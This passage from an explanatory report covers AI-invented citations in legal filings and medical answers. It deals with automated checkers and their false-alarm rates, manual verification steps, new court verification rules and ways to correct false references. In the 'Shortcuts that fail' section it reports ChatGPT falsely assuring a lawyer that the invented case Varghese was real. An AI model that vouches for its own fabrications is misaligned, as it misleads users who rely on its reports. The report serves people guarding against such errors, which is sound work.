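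Institutions also revise web pages without changing the address. If College A changes "10 mg" to "5 mg" on a page, a checker that fetches the page today will reject an accurate quotation from last year and accept one that gives the new wording last year's date. The checker needs dated copies to tell which version the reference describes. A complete list of an institution's publications would help even more, because a document's absence from the list would be strong evidence that the institution never issued it.

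### Checkers for court filings

Published US rulings are easier to check because the citation works as an identifier. A program can look up the volume and page and confirm that the named case starts there. This lookup would have exposed *Varghese*, and a program with a record of where each ruling ends could have caught Renfer's citation of a page that does not exist.

Detecting invented quotations requires the full text of the ruling. Software can search it for the quoted words, if it allows for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to mark changes. This would probably have caught most of the 16 invented quotations in *Fletcher* without a judge model. A misreported outcome, like the one in the *Farris* brief, is harder to detect because the person or model checking it must understand the ruling.

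Charlotin's automatic checker succeeded in the Kansas case, but one success does not show how many invented citations it misses or how many real ones it wrongly flags. No independent test of a checker for court filings seems to have measured either. False alarms could be a serious problem, because the most common error HalluHard's judge model made on legal references was rejecting real ones it could not find. A fair test would need a sample of real filings, including citations to unpublished rulings and tribunal decisions. Lawyers would first check the citations, and testers would then add a known number of errors of each type.

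### How many flags are right

Suppose that a checker catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 4% of real ones. If 5% of 1,000 references are invented, it will produce

50 × 0.95 ≈ 48 true alarms and 950 × 0.04 = 38 false alarms

About 56% of the checker's flags will be right. It will miss two or three invented references among the roughly 915 it passes, so a pass is much more reliable than a flag. But a pass doesn't show whether the document supports the claim.

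The result depends heavily on where the references come from. The table below applies the same checker to 1,000 references at three rates. The highest is Seifi and Seyfi's figure for chatbots without search, and the lowest is what Zhao and colleagues estimated for papers in PubMed Central:

| Share of references invented | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
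| 28.3% | 269 | 29 | 90% |
| 5% | 48 | 38 | 56% |
| 0.27% | 3 | 40 | 6% |

Real checkers may do worse. If 5% of references were faulty, only 5% to 10% of each checker's flags would be right at the error rates that Badalova and Mayr measured. At the rates in CiteTracer's own test, about 61% of flags would be right for clean entries and 44% for PDFs.

If a second, equally accurate checker made independent errors, running it on the flagged references would keep about 45 of the correct flags and only one or two of the false ones, so about 97% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two checkers that search the same databases will both flag a real guideline that is missing from them.

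### When to block, warn or ask a person

Whether to block a flagged reference depends on the probability p that it is false, the harm h of letting a false one through and the cost c of blocking a real one. Blocking does less expected damage than letting it through when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(c + h)

If a false reference does nine times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one, it makes sense to block any reference with more than a 10% probability of being false. A chatbot that gives drug doses should therefore block at a lower probability than a tool that suggests background reading. The chatbot also has to block the whole sentence. If it removes only the reference and leaves "College A recommends 20 mg", the false attribution remains and the reader has less to check.

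Blocking a reference is reasonable when the source of record contradicts it, for example when a quotation is missing from the complete text of a ruling. If the checker has merely found nothing, a warning is more accurate. The checker in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) separates these cases by labelling each citation as existing, fabricated or unresolved. In a sample of 100 citations that people also labelled, its "existing" label was right 97% of the time and its "fabricated" label 88%. The unresolved group contained both real papers with incomplete records and invented papers that partly resembled real ones.

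When a wrong flag could seriously harm someone, a person should decide whether the reference is false. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, listed more than 600 submissions for rejection over fabricated references. Li and colleagues warn that a checker's mistake could damage an author's reputation, and say that someone should verify every flag before an editor acts on it. At ten minutes a reference, checking the 86 flags in the 5% example would still take only about 14 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 references.

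## Checking a reference by hand and correcting a false one

Someone about to rely on an answer can resolve most doubts about a reference with five checks, in this order:

1. Does the document exist at the source of record?
2. Is it current?
3. Does it apply in this jurisdiction, or to this patient?
4. Does the passage support the claim?
5. Is the number or quotation exact?

The first three checks come first because they are usually quick and can make the rest unnecessary. For example, there is little point in comparing the wording of a withdrawn guideline. If an answer names an institution but no document, as Gemini's did on vaping, the reader has to find the institution's own page on the subject and then continue from the second check.

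### Where to look

These are the main sources of record in the United States and the United Kingdom:

| Claim | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | The court's own website, or PACER, the federal courts' paid records system | For England and Wales, the National Archives' Find Case Law service |
| Clinical guideline | The website of the issuing body, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a specialist society | NICE's website for NICE guidance, or a medical college's website for its own |
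| Dose | Prescribing information in Drugs@FDA, the database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The summary of product characteristics, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |
| Regulator's decision | The *Federal Register* for federal rules, or the regulator's website for approvals and warnings | The regulator's own pages, such as the MHRA's safety alerts on GOV.UK |

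The volume and page cited for a ruling should lead to a case with the right parties, court and year. The Tenth Circuit's *Flux Drive, et al. v. Sparks, et al.*, for example, has a page on the court's website, which also offers a search of decisions and a link to PACER. A docket shows whether someone appealed the ruling, but not whether a court overruled it years later in a different case. The reader needs a citator to find that out, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which lists later decisions that cite the ruling and flags those that weaken it. A ruling that still stands may not bind the court in question, since a Ninth Circuit decision does not bind a judge in Texas. The reader should also check the pages around a quotation, because the words may come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument.

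The issuing body's page for a guideline usually gives its status, and the guideline's scope section describes the patients it covers. The wording matters too, because NICE generally uses "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weaker one. An answer that turns "consider" into "offer" misstates the guideline even if the drug and dose are right. The United States has no national equivalent of NICE, and its government closed its central guideline database in 2018, so American readers have to check with each issuing body.

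A reader checking a dose has to find out whether the named body recommends it and whether it is right for the patient. The official product information shows what the regulator approved, but a medical college may have good reasons to recommend something else. A dose that differs from the product information is therefore a reason to ask a pharmacist, but not proof that the answer misquoted the college. To see whether the dose fits the patient, the reader has to compare age, weight, kidney function and the condition being treated. The reader also has to compare the unit, the route and whether the figure is per dose, per day or per kilogram, because a unit error made ChatGPT's baclofen answer wrong by a factor of 1,000.

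The most common confusion about a regulator's decision is probably between a proposal and a final rule, and the *Federal Register* publishes both. The same confusion could arise with a court's rule. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule on AI in court filings and took comments until 18 October, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court posted the final rule in November, to take effect at the start of 2027. If a model had written in September that the Tenth Circuit "requires" lawyers to certify their citations, the attribution would have been false, even with a link to the court's own proposal.

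Official texts can also change after publication. Three weeks after issuing its opinion in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court told all publishers to correct several punctuation marks in it. Those changes were trivial, but anyone who needs exact wording should use the current official copy and note the date.

### A worked example

This invented example uses the imaginary College A again. A doctor asks a chatbot for a drug's starting dose. The chatbot answers that College A recommends 20 mg once a day for adults, and cites section 4 of the college's 2023 guideline with a working link.

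The doctor finds the guideline on the college's list of current publications, with the right title and year and no later update. It covers adults with the patient's condition and excludes people with severe kidney disease, which the patient does not have. The answer has now passed three checks. But section 4 gives a starting dose of 5 mg. The doctor searches the rest of the document for "20 mg" and "20mg", then reads the dosing chart in the appendix by eye, since it is an image and can't be searched. The guideline does not mention 20 mg.

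The 2016 version gives 10 mg, so the answer is not simply out of date. The figure may have come from the regulator's product information, which gives 20 mg as the maximum daily dose, but the attribution would still be false.

The doctor can now be confident that College A's 2023 guideline recommends starting at 5 mg and does not contain the 20 mg dose. The college might have recommended 20 mg in another document, but the doctor does not need to rule that out to choose a safe dose for the patient. The chatbot's dose was four times what the guideline recommends. The doctor records the guideline's version, the section and the date of the check so that anyone else who has seen the chatbot's answer can quickly confirm the mistake.

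### Shortcuts that fail

A chatbot may confirm a reference that it invented, because the invention may be just as plausible to the model the second time, particularly if its earlier answer is still in the conversation. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. A chatbot can help to find the official page, but a person then has to open the page and read it.

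The New South Wales rule on verification shows why it is important to check the current text. The law firm Barry Nilsson's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice* says that lawyers cannot complete verification by using a generative AI program. But in a notice of 28 January 2025, the Supreme Court of NSW (2025) announced that it had inserted the word "solely" into the relevant paragraph, so lawyers can use AI in checking as long as it is not the only check. The firm may have written its summary before the change, or simplified the rule.

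AI summaries at the top of search results are no safer. The English prosecutor's invented precedent reportedly came from one, and a summary can repeat an error from several websites. Its links may be useful, but the summary is not evidence that a document exists.

A working link is also weak evidence, even inside a professional database. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real case at the same volume and page. A lawyer who clicked the link without comparing the case names could mistake the real ruling for the one cited.

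A failed search does not prove that a document does not exist. The institution may have moved the page, the ruling may be unpublished, or the model may have garbled the title of a real guideline. Find Case Law, for example, does not hold every English judgment. A second search should use details that are less likely to be garbled, such as a docket number or the parties' names, and should include the institution's archive of withdrawn documents. If that fails, the institution may be able to confirm whether the document exists, as the Eleventh Circuit's clerk did with *Varghese*. Until then, the checker can say only that they could not find the document, which is still reason enough not to rely on the reference.

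Coale (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, suggests looking for a single case cited repeatedly for similar points, and for quotations that seem too good to be true. These are worth checking first when there are too many references to check at once. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal of July 2026, the invented quotations stated exactly what the lawyer wanted to argue. According to Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), the judges thought he should have been suspicious because one quotation supposedly came from the state's Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had not found it when he researched the same issue for the trial court.

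The way someone asks for a reference can also be a warning sign. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Kusmin Amarsingh, whom the Tenth Circuit fined in February 2026, told the court she had made an argument and then asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support it. Such a request presupposes that a supporting case exists. Asking what the court has decided on the point, including any decisions against the argument, would at least allow for the answer that no case supports it.

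### Rules that require a check

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require people filing in the state's courts to check their citations. Under *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a court can impose penalties for a violation, ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

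The rule does not mention AI. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI, each in its own way. The Supreme Court replaced those orders with a single duty of accuracy, and local courts may no longer impose their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. Signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could breach it. Judges decide whether to impose a penalty.

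Other courts have chosen different triggers and different checks:

| Court | What the filer must verify | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Every filing |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | A person has checked all authorities and quotations | Filings prepared with AI |
| Connecticut state courts | Citations, authorities and evidence | When generative AI produced them |
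| Land and Environment Court of New South Wales | Authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | Written arguments prepared with generative AI |
| Federal court in Kansas | The filer has personally reviewed each authority | When the court orders it |

The Connecticut rule, described in Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, allows penalties that could end a case. The Tenth Circuit's rule lets judges impose fines, treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal. The Kansas court's powers come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026), which also lets the court demand a sworn statement naming the AI tool and the passages it generated. The New South Wales wording comes from the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*. UNSW's *GenAI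 use in litigation* (2026) lists a 2025 Queensland direction on the accuracy of references, which several of the state's other courts and tribunals have adopted. Pennsylvania may adopt a similar requirement, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

In the California case *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer had added AI-generated quotations during breaks in another trial and expected his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The court held that a check by the paralegal would not have been enough, because the state bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output and he had never intended to read the cases himself.

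### Whether new rules are needed

Many lawyers think existing duties are enough. Elrod reports that the Fifth Circuit proposed making filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 comments the court received argued that lawyers already had to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder instead. In England, the Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers, took a similar view of its members' professional standards.

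The fullest version of this argument is in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, the advisory body for civil justice in England and Wales. The paper proposed no new rule for written legal arguments, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for each document. So many ordinary legal tools now include AI that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and a compulsory declaration could lead to further questions and delays. The council also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. It was more concerned about evidence, which should be in a witness's own words. Its final report in October recommended that courts require declarations of AI use in witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to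 declare AI use" to court* (2026).

These are good objections to disclosure rules, but weaker ones to a rule like Florida's, which requires accuracy, not disclosure of AI use. Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, gave the main practical reason for acting. He acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly. Existing duties also have gaps. For example, Rule 11 did not cover Renfer's invented quotations, but a duty to cite accurately would have. People who represent themselves owe no professional duties, and the Civil Justice Council's proposals did not cover them, although they account for most of the British cases in Lee's tracker. A statement above the signature line may be the first warning they receive.

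Florida's rule probably does less about misreported rulings. dwlangham (2026) points out in *A Positive Step* that the rule makes authorities easier to find but does not address whether they are relevant. A filing that cites a real case with the right page number might satisfy the rule even if it misstates what the court decided, depending on how judges interpret "accurately cited". This matters because, as Elrod notes, AI errors in filings are now often false quotations and false statements about real cases. The New South Wales test includes relevance, so it comes closer to the fourth check.

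Another proposal, described in National Law Review, would require lawyers to link to every authority they cite. This would take little effort and expose many invented cases before a judge reads the filing. But it would not stop lawyers from linking to real cases that do not support their arguments.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors. A short, general duty of accuracy is still worth having because it adds almost no work for careful filers, but the evidence does not yet show that it changes how careless filers behave.

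Doctors have less specific guidance. The Medical Republic's *AI walks into the doctor’s office… but GPs say not so fast* reports that the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners urges extreme care with conversational AI. Rob Hosking, who chairs one of its committees, told members that "you really have to check it". The college adds that tools designed for doctors are likely to be more reliable than general chatbots. But doctors do not have to certify a reference before acting on it, and no opponent will look it up afterwards. Patients have even less help. The University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* announces a guide that researchers are still preparing, and warns that for now users have to tell sound advice from invented advice on their own.

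### Correcting a false reference

Whoever finds a false reference should first tell the people who might act on it, before investigating how the mistake happened. If the reference concerns a drug dose, those people are the prescriber, the pharmacist and anyone already giving or taking the drug. Staff should then correct the medical record with a dated note and keep the original entry, so that later readers can see what the patient received and why.

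Lawyers who find a false reference in their own filing have to tell the court. Elrod wrote that if Heather Hersh had found the errors in her brief herself, she should have alerted the judges immediately and asked permission to file a correct version. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer learned of the invented quotations from his opponents' motion for sanctions. His written response expressed regret for "any errors" without listing them. He identified and withdrew the false statements in a letter sent only days before the hearing, more than three months after he learned of the problem. The court fined him $1,500 and rejected his argument that the delay had harmed nobody, since his opponents and the judges had spent time on the false citations.

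A useful correction identifies each false statement, explicitly withdraws it, and makes clear whether the argument still stands without the false authority and what real authority, if any, replaces it. The lawyer should also send the correction to the opposing side and the client. The main reason to act quickly is that a judge may be about to rely on the filing, though prompt candour also often leads to a lighter sanction.

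A reader who finds a false reference in a published report or paper should send the editor or issuing department the exact reference and a record of the searches that failed. The publisher should mark the correction on the document itself, because a silent replacement leaves people who downloaded the first version unaware of the change. The reader may need to follow up, since publishers had left more than 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit uncorrected. The reader should also tell the institution that the reference falsely names, which can confirm that the document does not exist and, if many people are asking for it, publish a notice as the ICRC did. Reporting a chatbot's false answer to its developer may help future users, but it won't reach people who have already read the answer.

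### Invented citations inside real judgments

A court that punishes a lawyer for using an invented citation has to keep the citation in its judgment, because readers need to know what the lawyer did. A hurried reader or a search tool might then find it in the official text and take it for a real one. To reduce this risk, the two main American legal databases now add warnings and remove links.

According to UNC Law Library, an editor's note on Westlaw states that the document discusses unverified citations, probably generated by a party's or lawyer's AI tools. The note adds that these citations "are not attributable to the Court" and that links are unavailable. This wording is accurate for most cases, but it would be wrong if the judge had adopted the invented citations in the order, as happened in the Georgia divorce case.

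Lexis was changing its system in June 2026. Its new notice warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Lexis also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it. The planned categories distinguish an entirely fictional citation from a fictional name attached to a real citation, and a made-up quotation from a made-up holding. Readers would then know whether to look for a different case or reread the real one. The new system should also stop linking invented cases to real ones.

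On 5 June 2026, 889 cases on Lexis carried its older warning and 797 on Westlaw carried Westlaw's. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at the start of that month. The three collections have different contents and criteria, so the differences between these counts do not show how many cases each database missed. The warnings usually appear on decisions in which a judge has already discussed the problem. If a judge relied on an invented case without noticing, the judgment would probably carry no warning until someone else found the error, so a decision without a warning may still cite an invented case.

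*Varghese* is some evidence that careful marking works. In the three years after Judge Castel attached it to his ruling, other courts cited *Mata* more than 250 times but named *Varghese* only once, in *Fletcher*, as an example of a fake. By contrast, Google Scholar counted 43 citations to a single nonexistent academic paper. But *Varghese* is the best-known invented case, so lesser-known ones may be harder to contain.
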